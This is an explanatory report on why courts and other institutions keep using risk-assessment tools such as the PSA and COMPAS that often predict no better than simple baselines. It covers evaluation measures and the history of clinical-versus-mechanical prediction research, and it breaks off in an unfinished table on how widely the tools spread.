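# Why institutions keep using algorithms shown to perform no better than simple baselines

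## Risk tools, simple baselines and how the two are compared

A risk tool is a formula, checklist or model that scores how likely a person or case is to have a given outcome, such as a new arrest or a missed court date. Courts use risk tools when they decide whom to release, and hospitals, schools and public agencies use them to decide whom to treat, help or inspect. For most of a century, researchers have compared these tools with simple baselines, which are basic methods that a tool should outperform, such as a two-factor rule, a short points score or the guesses of untrained people. The tools have often performed no better than the baselines, but many institutions have kept using them.

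In June and July 2022, researchers from Loyola University Chicago spent three days watching a Chicago bond court on its public livestream. At each hearing, the judge asked the defendant's name, appointed a public defender if there was no private lawyer, and read the charges. A pretrial services officer then read out the defendant's scores on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a nine-factor risk tool developed with funding from the foundation now called Arnold Ventures. The prosecutor described the alleged crime and the defendant's record, the defence lawyer cited community ties or a job in response, and the judge set the bond. Stemen, Stemen and colleagues report in *Estimating the Impact of the Pretrial Fairness Act* that the median hearing lasted four minutes and some lasted only one. Judges gave a reason for their decision in 28 of the 54 cases, and in those cases they named the PSA score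 more often than any other factor.

Illinois abolished cash bail in September 2023. That autumn, Loyola's Center for Criminal Justice (CCJ) returned to the same four counties and found that the median hearing was about as long as before. The exception was hearings at which the state asked for detention, for which CCJ found medians of 10 to 30 minutes, depending on the county.

### From a court record to a score

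The numbers that the officer reads out come from a short sum. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which supports courts that use the tool, lists nine factors in *How the PSA Works*: the person's age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier misdemeanour convictions, earlier felony convictions, earlier violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Each factor carries points. The totals are converted into two scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. A locally written table then matches the scores to suggested release conditions, which the judge may ignore. The arithmetic is simple enough to do on paper, but APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) strictly prohibits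 manual scoring, to avoid human error.

The judge usually knows things that the risk score leaves out. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first hearing after an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident in every case, and in some cases the defence lawyer added how long the person had lived in the area and whether they had work and family there. When the clerk's office supplied the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the printout gave the scores, a recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on.

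The PSA's developers, Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp, based its point values on about 750,000 past cases. According to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019), they ran a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the odds of an outcome, and rounded the results to make scoring easier. They chose from hundreds of candidate factors and found that answers from interviews did not improve the predictions.

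Most tools in the courts have a similar history. Chouldechova and Lum (2020), in *The Present and Future of AI in Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Instruments*, name half a dozen others whose developers fitted a regression to old records and then adjusted the weights by hand. They list two exceptions that use more complex machine learning, both in Pennsylvania: a prison classification system for women, and a model that sets supervision levels for people on probation or parole in Philadelphia. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, searched for advanced machine learning in deployed crime-risk tools and identified one case, also in Pennsylvania, at the parole board. One likely reason such methods are rare is that they help most with the intricate patterns in images, sound and text, whereas a court file reduces to an age, a charge and a few counts.

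Calling these checklists "AI" hides how simple they are. The US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) adopts an official definition of AI that sets no minimum level of complexity, and describes AI in criminal justice as still mostly conventional statistics. The checklists are common. Close to two-thirds of US jurisdictions used a pretrial tool in 2019, according to a survey cited in APPR's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023).

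### Four baselines

"No better than" can refer to at least four baselines. The simplest is to predict the most common outcome for everyone, which requires no information about any individual. The second is a rule that uses two or three factors from a person's record. The third is the guesses of untrained people who read a short description of each case, as online participants did in Dressel and Farid's 2018 test of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending. The fourth is the judgment of the professionals whom the tool advises. This last baseline matters most to a court deciding whether to adopt a tool, since those professionals will make the decisions either way.

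A tool can tie with one simple baseline and beat another. In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) used 165,000 nonviolent cases from a large American city to build a pretrial rule based on age and past missed court dates. A defendant aged 18 to 20 gets 8 points, and the points fall with age to zero at 51. One missed court date adds 6 points, and four or more add 10. Under this rule, the court releases anyone who scores below 10.5 without bail. A 35-year-old with one missed date (2 + 6 = 8) is released, while a 23-year-old with the same record (6 + 6 = 12) has to post bail.

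Jung and colleagues compared this two-factor rule with a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, which used 64 features of each case. The two performed almost identically, and both did much better than the judges. They estimated that the two-factor rule would release 84% of defendants without bail, compared with the 69% released by the judges, while the share who miss a court date would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. A writer could therefore correctly describe the random forest as an improvement on the judges or as no improvement on the two-factor rule, depending on the baseline chosen.

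Professionals are an awkward baseline because they differ so much that a tool might well outperform one and not another. In Jung and colleagues' data, some judges released more than 90% of defendants without bail and others about half. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) matched similar cases from bail hearings held by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The same magistrate reached the same result in similar cases 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time.

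Manchanda and colleagues also found that most of the magistrates already follow something close to a checklist. After setting aside between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases as unexplainable by any simple rule, they reproduced at least 85% of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates with a small decision tree. That figure is somewhat less impressive when compared with the baseline of always predicting the most common outcome. The magistrates refused release on a personal bond (one that requires no cash up front) in 82.5% of all 22,361 cases, so always predicting "refused" would be right that often.

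### What the measures measure

That last comparison depends on the *base rate*, the share of all cases in which the outcome happens. Base rates vary a lot even within one court. In the first year of the Dane County data, 29% of arrestees missed a court date, 28% had a new arrest or charge, and 6% had a violent one. *Accuracy*, the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct, means little without the base rate.

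Suppose police rearrest 110 of 1,000 released defendants before trial, a base rate of 11%. Predicting that no one will be rearrested is correct for 890 of them, an accuracy of 89%, but it doesn't distinguish higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones. Now suppose a tool flags 200 defendants as likely to be rearrested, and 60 of them are.

| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
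| Flagged | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 750 | 800 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

The tool is right about 810 people, or 81%: the 60 it flagged who were arrested again and the 750 it didn't flag who weren't. Predicting that nobody will be arrested again is right for 89%. But 30% of the people the tool flags are arrested again, against about 6% of the rest, so a court with 200 places in a supervision programme would much prefer the tool's list to a random one. Accuracy therefore ranks the tool below a prediction that can't help the court choose whom to supervise.

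With any risk tool, flagging a group of people raises accuracy only if more than half of them go on to have the outcome. In the data used to develop the PSA, the rates of new arrests at scores 1 to 6 were 10%, 15%, 23%, 30%, 48% and 55%, so predicting an arrest was more accurate than predicting none only at score 6. The rate of missed court dates peaked at 40% and the rate of violent arrests at 11%, so on those two scales no cut-off could be more accurate than predicting that nobody would have the outcome. The scores still clearly separate people by risk. Whether a 40% chance of a missed court date justifies bail depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly treat the choice of cut-off as a value judgement that data can't settle.

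Researchers usually avoid choosing a cut-off by reporting the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that a tool gives a random case with the outcome a higher score than a random case without it, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. In the example, if one person is drawn from the 110 with the outcome and one from the 890 without it, the chance that the tool flags only the first is 60/110 × 750/890, or about 46%. In another 47% of pairs, it treats both people alike. Adding half of those ties gives an AUC of 0.69. The "nobody" baseline treats every pair alike, so it scores 0.5.

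An AUC of 0.69 is respectable in this field. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found values from 0.57 to 0.75 in the 16 large studies done by people other than the tools' developers. *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes*, from the Washington think tank R Street, gives the labels in common use, which are "fair" for 0.55 to 0.63 and "good" for 0.64 to 0.70. The tool in the example is good by that scale, although 140 of the 200 people it flags have no new arrest. Fazel and colleagues declined to use such labels because they are inconsistent from study to study. The AUC also compares a tool with guessing, not with a simple baseline, so a "good" value doesn't show whether age and a count of missed court dates would have scored the same.

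The AUC also ignores the size of the predicted probabilities. If every probability were halved, the ranking would stay the same, and so would the AUC. *Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match the frequencies that follow. Among people to whom a well-calibrated tool gives a 10% risk, about 10% should have the outcome. A judge who takes a "30%" risk literally is relying on calibration, but hardly anyone checks it. Of the 36 validation studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed, two reported it, both for Static-99, a checklist that predicts sexual reoffending. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there turned out to be. In the other, the ratio was 1.3, with a margin of error that included a perfect match. Calibration can also worsen over time. Chouldechova and Lum point out that if a county starts a programme that gets more people to court, a tool built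 on older records will then overstate the risk of missing court.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

All of these measures require knowing what happened to each person, which is often impossible. A defendant who is jailed until trial cannot skip court, so the records contain outcomes only for the people judges released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. *Selective labels* are outcomes that are visible for some decisions and missing for others. The PSA's developers, for example, started with 1.5 million records and used about half, excluding incomplete files and people who stayed in detention.

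*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) shows that the gap is lopsided, using an example from a small-loans company. The company could check whether a borrower repaid if loan officers had approved a loan that the model would have refused, but not if they had refused one that the model would have approved, because no loan was made. Similarly, old bail records can test a tool that is stricter than the judges, but they are a poor test of a more lenient one, which is the kind that most bail reformers want.

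To fill the gap, Jung and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened to defendants if the judge had made the other decision. This assumes that defendants with the same recorded features are alike whichever way the judge ruled, so the estimates are less reliable the more judges respond to things in the courtroom that were not recorded. The researchers tested how far such hidden information could shift their results and judged the conclusions robust, but the figure of 84% released is still an estimate, because the policy was never tried.

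Even when an outcome can be observed, it may not be the one a tool claims to predict. Tools that claim to predict reoffending generally predict arrest, and critics cited by Chouldechova and Lum argue that biased policing makes white people who reoffend less likely to be arrested than people of colour who reoffend. Missed court dates are less open to this bias because they depend much less on where the police patrol.

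### Three questions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort the research on court tools by whether it asks if a tool predicts the outcome, if it predicts better than people do, or if people decide better when they have it. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. A tool with an AUC of 0.69 ranks defendants far better than chance, but a judge who has read the police affidavit may rank them just as well. A tool can also predict better than judges and still not change their decisions, if they disregard it or if it mostly recommends what they would have done anyway.

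The questions also call for different evidence. Researchers can partly test whether a tool predicts by using old records. Comparing it with judges is harder, because bail and sentencing decisions depend on more than a forecast. A judge may jail someone for a grave crime despite considering them low-risk, and a researcher who reads that sentence as a prediction will score it as an error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. Testing whether people decide better with a tool requires comparing live decisions made with and without it, because, as D'Amour notes, a researcher can rerun software on last year's cases but not the official who decided them. A randomised trial in Dane County made this comparison, and early results showed little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

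Dyevre and Shahvaroughi read the evidence as showing that court tools have real predictive power, that comparisons with human judgement give mixed results, and that the effects on actual decisions have so far been modest at most. Their scheme has no separate category for comparisons with the two-factor rule. It needs one, because a tool can predict well, and even better than judges, without outperforming that rule.

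This report is about why so many institutions keep using a tool even when people or a two-factor rule predict just as well, or when officials decide no better with its score than without it.

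## Simple sums predict as well as fitted formulas, 1928–1979

In 1926, prisoners killed a deputy warden while escaping from an Illinois prison. Police found letters in his office about a scheme in which he and other officials sold parole for cash and political favours. According to Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, the governor responded to calls to abolish parole by appointing a commission of independent experts. One member, the University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, wrote a chapter of the commission's 1928 report that included a parole table, which Illinois prisons began using a few years later. For several decades, versions of this table were the only statistical risk tools in American criminal justice.

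### One point per factor

Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three prisons, and sorted them by 21 factors, such as type of offence, number of associates and nationality. According to Schuessler's *Parole Prediction* (1955), a man earned one point for each factor on which his category violated parole less often than parolees as a whole. A factor that halved the violation rate therefore counted the same as one that barely lowered it. Burgess then grouped the men by total points and calculated how many in each group had violated parole. His published table covers 1,000 men.

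| Points | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

These figures give an AUC of about 0.79, which is above the range that Fazel and colleagues found for modern sentencing tools. The comparison favors Burgess, because he tested his points on the same men whose records he had used to set them. His table also looks weaker when judged by accuracy. Of the 1,000 men, 285 violated parole, so predicting success for everyone produces 285 errors. Predicting failure for the 110 men with six points or fewer, and success for the rest, produces 243 errors, a reduction of 15%. That was typical of the period. Schuessler cites a 1949 review of 22 published parole tables in which the average reduction was 16%.

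Some of the 21 factors would be unacceptable today. Stevenson and Cox list race or nationality, "mental age", and a "social type" such as hobo, gangster or ne'er-do-well. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society, although most of his research was about neighbourhoods and social conditions. Almost all the information dated from around the time of sentencing, so a prisoner could do little in prison to improve his score.

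Laune explains in *A Technique for Developing Criteria of Parolability* that Illinois hired sociologists, including him, to score every male prisoner who came before the parole board. He suspected that the files missed things other prisoners knew, so in 1934 he asked several inmates for their hunches about 150 men they knew. By 1950 the outcomes were known for 110 of those men. In this early test of a risk tool against lay predictions, Schuessler reports, the hunches did slightly worse than Burgess's points, and neither did much better than the overall rate.

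Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck objected to the equal points in 1930, arguing that some factors separate violators from non-violators much better than others and should count for more. Their table used six weighted factors. In 1931, George Vold tested the objection by scoring 1,192 Minnesota men with and without weights. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.92, where 1 means perfect agreement, so he concluded that weighting had little influence.

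Later studies mostly supported Vold's finding. Lloyd Ohlin showed that a table with 12 factors did as well as one with all 21. In 1954 Bernard Kirby used least squares, the standard method for finding the best-fitting weights, on the records of 455 federal parolees. His table did slightly better than one with arbitrary weights, and made about 10% fewer errors than predicting the same outcome for everyone. Changes in society caused larger problems than the choice of weights. Michael Hakeem checked a 1938 Illinois table against men paroled in 1939 and 1940. Violations had fallen at every score, and the table overpredicted them by about 13% on average.

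### Formulas against experts

While the parole researchers mostly compared formulas with one another, psychologists were more interested in whether a formula could replace an expert. In 1954 Paul Meehl of the University of Minnesota published a book reviewing about 20 studies of the question. The studies compared *clinical* prediction, in which a professional weighs the facts in their head, with *statistical* or *mechanical* prediction, in which a fixed rule combines them, so the same facts always give the same answer. In almost every study, the rules did as well as the professionals or better. Ten years later, Meehl knew of only one study in which the clinicians had done better, and another psychologist, Lewis Goldberg, disputed that result.

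Grove and Meehl later gathered 136 comparisons in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and reached the same conclusion. In the meta-analysis *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and clinical prediction in 6% to 16%, with the rest close to ties. The figures most favourable to formulas amount to roughly 64 wins, 64 ties and 8 losses in 136 studies.

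When a formula and an expert predict equally well, the formula is still the better choice if it costs less than the expert's time. Formulas also kept their advantage over experienced clinicians and across different kinds of judgement. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, which counts against the expectation that a face-to-face hearing will reveal what a file can't.

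One explanation is that experts are good at noticing what matters but combine it poorly. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors recorded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

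Dawes knew of no study in which experts predicted better than a formula when both used the same recorded facts. He limits his claim to such comparisons, so the results can't show that a bail tool will beat a judge who has also read the police affidavit.

### Dawes's five comparisons

If experts are weak at combining facts, how carefully does a formula have to combine them? Dawes calls a formula *proper* if its weights are chosen to fit the data as closely as possible, as in regression, and *improper* otherwise. The simplest improper method, *unit weighting*, puts the predictors on a common scale, reverses any that fall as the outcome rises, and adds them all with equal weight.

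Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had compared several kinds of weights on five sets of predictions:

- **Diagnosis:** 29 clinical psychologists looked at 11 personality-test scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients and judged whether the patient was neurotic or psychotic.
- **Grades, two sets of judges:** 80 graduate students at Illinois and 41 at Oregon predicted the first-year grades of 90 Illinois psychology students from 10 measures, including test scores and ratings by peers.
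- **Faculty ratings:** an Oregon admissions committee rated applicants whom professors later rated as students. The formulas used an admission test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college.
- **Ellipses:** volunteers in a laboratory estimated the value of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness, using a rule that the experimenters had set and the volunteers had to learn.

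The table gives the correlation between each kind of prediction and the true outcome.

| | Human judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
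| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

For the random-weights column, Dawes and Corrigan generated 10,000 formulas for each dataset, drawing the weights at random and fixing only whether each predictor counted for or against the outcome. On average, these formulas matched or beat the human judges in every row. They also did about as well as the "model of the judge", a regression that imitates an expert's own predictions and then takes the expert's place. The experts' particular weights were therefore probably adding little to these models. This undercuts a popular theory, held by several psychologists, that the models beat the experts they imitated by capturing the experts' wisdom and removing the noise.

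Equal weights beat the judges in every row. They also beat fitted weights on new cases in three of the four rows where Dawes had a figure for both. The exception is diagnosis, which sample size helps explain. Dawes says regression needs 15 or 20 cases per predictor before its weights do better than equal ones. There were 9 cases per predictor in the grades data and 78 in the diagnosis data.

Few individual judges beat equal weights. Only 5 of the 29 psychologists did so at diagnosis, and none beat the fitted formula. None of the judges in the two grades studies beat equal weights. The faculty-ratings row is weaker evidence. The committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so its 0.19 is based on only 23 of the 111 students. All 23 had been admitted, so selective labels may make the committee's ratings look less accurate than they were.

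Sometimes a single number predicted about as well as a fitted formula. In another study that Dawes discusses, 43 loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which would go bankrupt within three years. They were right about 74% of the time. Fitted formulas reached about 78% in other researchers' tests, and the ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, reached 80%. With 60 firms, the gap between 78% and 80% is about one firm.

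Criminologists were running similar comparisons. In the Home Office's *Prediction methods in criminology* (1971), Frances Simon tried several ways of combining the records of young men on probation into a risk score. She found that the methods performed about equally well, and concluded that prediction worked only to a limited degree. She returned to the comparison in a 1972 journal article, *Statistical Methods of Making Prediction Instruments*.

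### Why weights matter so little

The reason is mostly algebra. Suppose every predictor has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let R be the matrix of correlations between them. One score adds up the predictors with weights w, and another uses weights v. The covariance of the two scores is w′Rv and their variances are w′Rw and v′Rv, so the scores correlate at

w′Rv / √(w′Rw · v′Rv)

Suppose three predictors each correlate at 0.3 with the other two. One formula gives them the weights w = (3, 2, 1), and the other weights them equally, with v = (1, 1, 1). Then w′Rv is 9.6, w′Rw is 20.6 and v′Rv is 4.8. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 9.6 / √98.88, or about 0.97, so the formulas rank people in nearly the same order.

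Now suppose that w holds the best possible weights and that the resulting score correlates at 0.30 with the outcome. The part of the outcome that this score leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with every predictor, since otherwise different weights would fit better. It is therefore uncorrelated with the plain sum too. The plain sum can predict the outcome only through its 0.97 correlation with the best-fit score, so it correlates with the outcome at 0.30 × 0.97, or about 0.29. Ignoring a threefold difference in importance lowers the correlation by about 0.01. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum" because moving some way from the best weights hardly changes the result.

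In practice, researchers don't know the best weights and have to estimate them from a sample, so the estimates partly fit chance patterns in that sample. In the grades data, predictions from the fitted weights correlated at 0.69 with the outcome for the students used to fit them and at 0.57 for new students. Equal weights avoid this problem because they aren't estimated. When the sample is small, errors in the estimated weights can easily reduce accuracy more than weighting everything equally would.

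A small average loss can still matter to individuals. If the two scores in the example follow bell curves and a court splits people at the median of each, about 8% of them will score above the median on one formula and below it on the other. Both formulas would predict almost equally well overall, but these people's results would depend on a choice of weights that the evidence barely supports.

### When plain sums fail

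The algebra assumes that every predictor's weight has the correct sign. If the most important of the three predictors gets a weight of −1 instead of 1, the plain sum's correlation with the best-fit score drops from 0.97 to 0.26, and its correlation with the outcome drops from 0.30 to about 0.08. Someone therefore has to know whether a higher value of each predictor goes with a higher or lower outcome. Dawes gives experts full credit for this knowledge, and quotes his earlier conclusion with Corrigan that "the whole trick" is knowing which variables to look at and then how to add.

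The choice of weights also matters more when predictors are negatively correlated. If two predictors are weighted (1, 2) and then (2, 1), the two sets of scores correlate at 0.89 when the predictors correlate at 0.3, at 0.80 when they are uncorrelated, and at only 0.50 when they correlate at −0.5. Negative correlations are common in groups that have already been through selection. Admitted students with poor test scores, for example, tend to have good grades, because applicants who were weak on both were usually rejected.

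Strong interactions are another problem. If a factor raises risk for young people and lowers it for older people, no single weight can be right for both. Milder interactions do little harm. The ellipses' values came from multiplying pairs of their features, but the plain sum still correlated with those values at 0.97 because increasing any feature always raised the value.

Very large samples remove the plain sum's advantage on new cases. With 750,000 records, as the PSA's developers had, regression can estimate a handful of weights almost exactly, and equal weights can at best match it. The gain from fitting may still be small because of the flat maximum. Images and text offer no sensible list of factors to add, because a single pixel isn't evidence for or against a diagnosis and a word's meaning depends on its neighbours. The case for plain sums is strongest for short lists of facts, such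 as those in a court file, when people already know whether each fact raises or lowers the predicted outcome.

Studies from these decades found that formulas usually matched or beat unaided experts who had the same facts, which is a reason to use a formula. They also found that elaborate formulas rarely did much better than plain sums, so an institution has reason not to pay much for one. A vendor can truthfully cite the first finding to sell a product that the second makes hard to justify. After 2016, researchers tested that possibility directly by comparing COMPAS with a rule based on two factors.

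### Why practitioners turn formulas down

For most of the twentieth century, critics more often complained that institutions ignored formulas that would have helped them. Schuessler notes that by 1955 Illinois was the only state that had provided for the use of parole tables, and attributes this to political, legal, economic and ideological circumstances. Dawes knew of four universities that used a formula to choose applicants, but only for initial screening. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried Goldberg's formula for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis but dropped it because it made obvious errors, even though no clinician was known to have outperformed it.

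A university vice-president told Dawes that his research proved only that he had used poor judges. A dean dismissed a correlation of 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the admissions committee, by saying "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes thought both were assuming, without evidence, that a much better predictor existed. He admitted that he also wanted the future to be predictable, and thought people disliked published correlations partly because they showed how unpredictable people are. Intuitive predictions come without a correlation, and experts remember their successes. Some experts also make their own predictions come true, like a waiter who neglects customers he expects to tip badly and then gets a bad tip.

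Dawes also responded to the complaint that choosing people by numbers is dehumanising. At a fair in Los Angeles, he overheard a young woman say it was horribly unfair that a psychology department had rejected her without an interview, because it couldn't know what she was like. Dawes agreed that it couldn't, but said an interview wouldn't have helped. He thought trusting a half-hour conversation over years of grades was itself unethical. His argument addresses accuracy better than it addresses her complaint, since she may have wanted a hearing even if it didn't improve the forecast.

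Psychologists later studied this question in experiments on *algorithm aversion*, the preference for human judgement over an algorithm that does as well or better. One of them, Berkeley Dietvorst, told Michelman in *When People Don't Trust Algorithms* that he had read Dawes's papers as a student and noticed that nobody was studying why people ignored the results.

Surveys give more direct but less reliable evidence. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment*, cite a 1987 survey of 163 organisational psychologists in which 2.5% used purely mechanical prediction when assessing people. They also ran two surveys of people who make or advise on hiring decisions. The first reached 93 people, nearly all German and many of them members of a group interested in evidence-based hiring, and 87% said they mostly combined information in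 their heads or in discussion. The second recruited 230 people, mostly Americans, through an online marketplace for paid tasks, and 82% said the same.

The two groups gave different reasons. In the German survey, 35% of those who did not always use a formula said they couldn't or didn't want to turn all their information into numbers, 30% had no formula available, and 24% said colleagues, managers or others would not accept one. Only 3% worried about their professional status. In the American survey, 23% mentioned status, 23% autonomy and 21% the loss of personal contact with other decision makers, while 16% said no formula was available. About a fifth of the German group believed the best decisions came from combining a formula with their own judgement.

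These answers need some caution because the participants picked from a list the researchers had written, and people may not know or admit why they prefer their own judgement. Many also misunderstood the question. In the American survey, 90% of those with degrees said their studies had covered the difference between the two methods, but only 7% of all participants could correctly classify three short examples after reading an explanation of the difference. In a separate focus group, one participant pointed out that a company may fill a particular job only once or twice a year, so it has little reason to design a formula for that job and few chances to check whether it works.

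Among the American participants who used formulas at least occasionally, 45% cited greater validity as a reason and 37% cited ease of use. In addition, 32% thought formulas were fairer, 22% thought they were legally safer, and only 2% thought they were cheaper.

In 1970 Dawes proposed that the fellowship committee at his own university, Oregon, use a points system to divide funding cuts among departments. He was told that "you can't systemize human judgment." Six months later the committee adopted such a system, after realising that it could not defend cutting fellowships by intuition, either politically or ethically. Dawes mentions no new evidence about accuracy from those six months.

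## Scored tools spread through the courts and sociologists explain adoption, 1970–2015

Like Oregon's fellowship committee, the US Board of Parole, which decided when federal prisoners could leave early, had trouble defending its decisions. Critics complained that the decisions were inconsistent and seldom explained. In October 1972 the Board began a pilot project that eventually gave prisoners explicit guidelines, written reasons and a right of appeal. The guidelines relied on a points table called the Salient Factor Score. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* describes the score's purpose as structuring discretion and making decisions more equal.

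A version from later in the decade had seven items: earlier convictions, earlier commitments to custody, age at the first commitment, whether the offence involved car theft or cheques, past violations of parole or probation, opiate dependence, and recent work or schooling. Scores ran from 0 to 11, and a high score meant good prospects. A hearing examiner looked up the score and the seriousness of the offence in a grid, which gave a range of months to serve. The guidelines assumed good conduct in prison, according to *Twenty Years of Operational Use of a Risk Prediction Instrument* (Hoffman, 1994). Disciplinary offences could delay release, and outstanding progress in a programme could bring it forward.

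Equal treatment requires a fixed rule, but the rule doesn't have to predict well. Two prisoners with the same record and the same offence would get similar release dates from the grid even if the score were useless as a forecast. The Board did test the score's forecasts on the prisoners whose records it had used to build the score and on two further samples. Its own staff did much of the research. Hoffman and Beck, its research director and a research assistant, wrote *Parole Decision-Making* (1974), which describes a score that Board members were already using.

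State parole boards also had reason to want help with prediction. *Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making* examined 1,035 decisions in Pennsylvania, using case files and questionnaires completed after the hearings. The researchers followed 838 released prisoners for a year and found that the board's predictions were virtually unrelated to what happened. A statistical device predicted better, and Pennsylvania drew on the research when it developed guidelines. The comparison probably overstates the device's advantage somewhat, because the board had already denied release to the prisoners who worried it most. That narrowed the range of its predictions, which would make even a good forecaster look worse.

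### Sponsors and their reasons

Canadian psychologists developed the Level of Service Inventory to produce a score that could guide treatment. Staff complete the revised version, the LSI-R, from an interview and the person's file. It covers ten areas of the person's life, such as work, companions, drug use and attitudes. Andrews, Bonta and Wormith (2006), who helped develop the Inventory, sorted assessment methods into four generations. The first was unaided judgement. They put the Salient Factor Score in the second because it consisted mostly of facts that nobody could change, and tools like their own, which added changeable needs, in the third. The fourth ties repeated assessments to a treatment plan.

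The evidence doesn't clearly show that each generation of tools predicts better than the last. Campbell, French and Gendreau (2007), in *Assessing the Utility of Risk Assessment Tools and Personality Measures*, pooled studies of violence by adult offenders and found that third-generation tools best predicted violence after release, while second-generation tools best predicted violence in prison. The case for including changeable needs is mainly practical. Skeem and Monahan (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, write that a parole board can advise a prisoner to learn job skills but not to undo an old assault. They add that such items are worthless if staff file them away, and that there is little direct evidence that changing them reduces violence.

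Companies sold tools on this promise of treatment. Northpointe marketed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) as a system for managing cases as well as scoring risk. By 2015 New York encouraged, but did not require, its use in several kinds of sentencing decisions. In 2011 Skeem and Monahan warned, without naming products, that companies were marketing complex, poorly validated systems by claiming they served treatment better than simple scores did. Their article discloses that Monahan had a financial stake in a competing tool.

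Virginia's legislature sponsored a risk tool to address a problem with prison space. It abolished parole in 1994 and asked a new sentencing commission whether a quarter of the drug and property offenders headed for prison could safely receive other sentences. According to *Assessing Risk*, Virginia was the first state to build a risk tool into its sentencing guidelines, which allow alternative sentences for offenders with low scores.

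A more complex formula predicted reoffending little better than the Virginia tool did. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared the tool with a random forest that also used exact age, race and many more details of criminal history. In predicting a new felony conviction within three years, the tool had an AUC of 0.579 and the random forest 0.591, with overlapping margins of error. Neither ranked offenders much better than guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5. Stevenson and Doleac concluded that the tool "appears sound" and attributed the low values to the similarity of the cases, all of them low-level and nonviolent.

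The Arnold foundation, a charity, offered the PSA to courts for free, and Kentucky began using it in 2013. The foundation wanted judges to release more low-risk defendants and rely less on cash bail. Because the score was calculated from court records, it also spared counties the cost of interviewing everyone they arrested. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) links the spread of risk tools to efforts to reduce mass incarceration. In 2018, Congress required one for federal prisons in the First Step Act.

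Only some of these purposes depend on a tool beating a simple baseline. A two-factor rule could have given federal prisoners equal treatment and sorted Virginia's offenders for diversion at less expense. But a probation officer could not have used it to decide whether to arrange drug treatment or help with finding a job. An agency that buys a long questionnaire to plan treatment may therefore have a good reason to keep it after learning that age and past convictions predict arrest just as well. This reason does not apply if a judge uses only the total score.

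### How far the tools spread

Parole tools spread well beyond Illinois. *The Future of Parole in America* (2017) found that most paroling authorities had adopted guidelines, decision instruments or risk tools. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) gives pretrial counts for about 2000 and 2022, and Stevenson and Doleac list the states that use scores at sentencing.

| Decision | Earlier use | Later use |
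|---|---|---|
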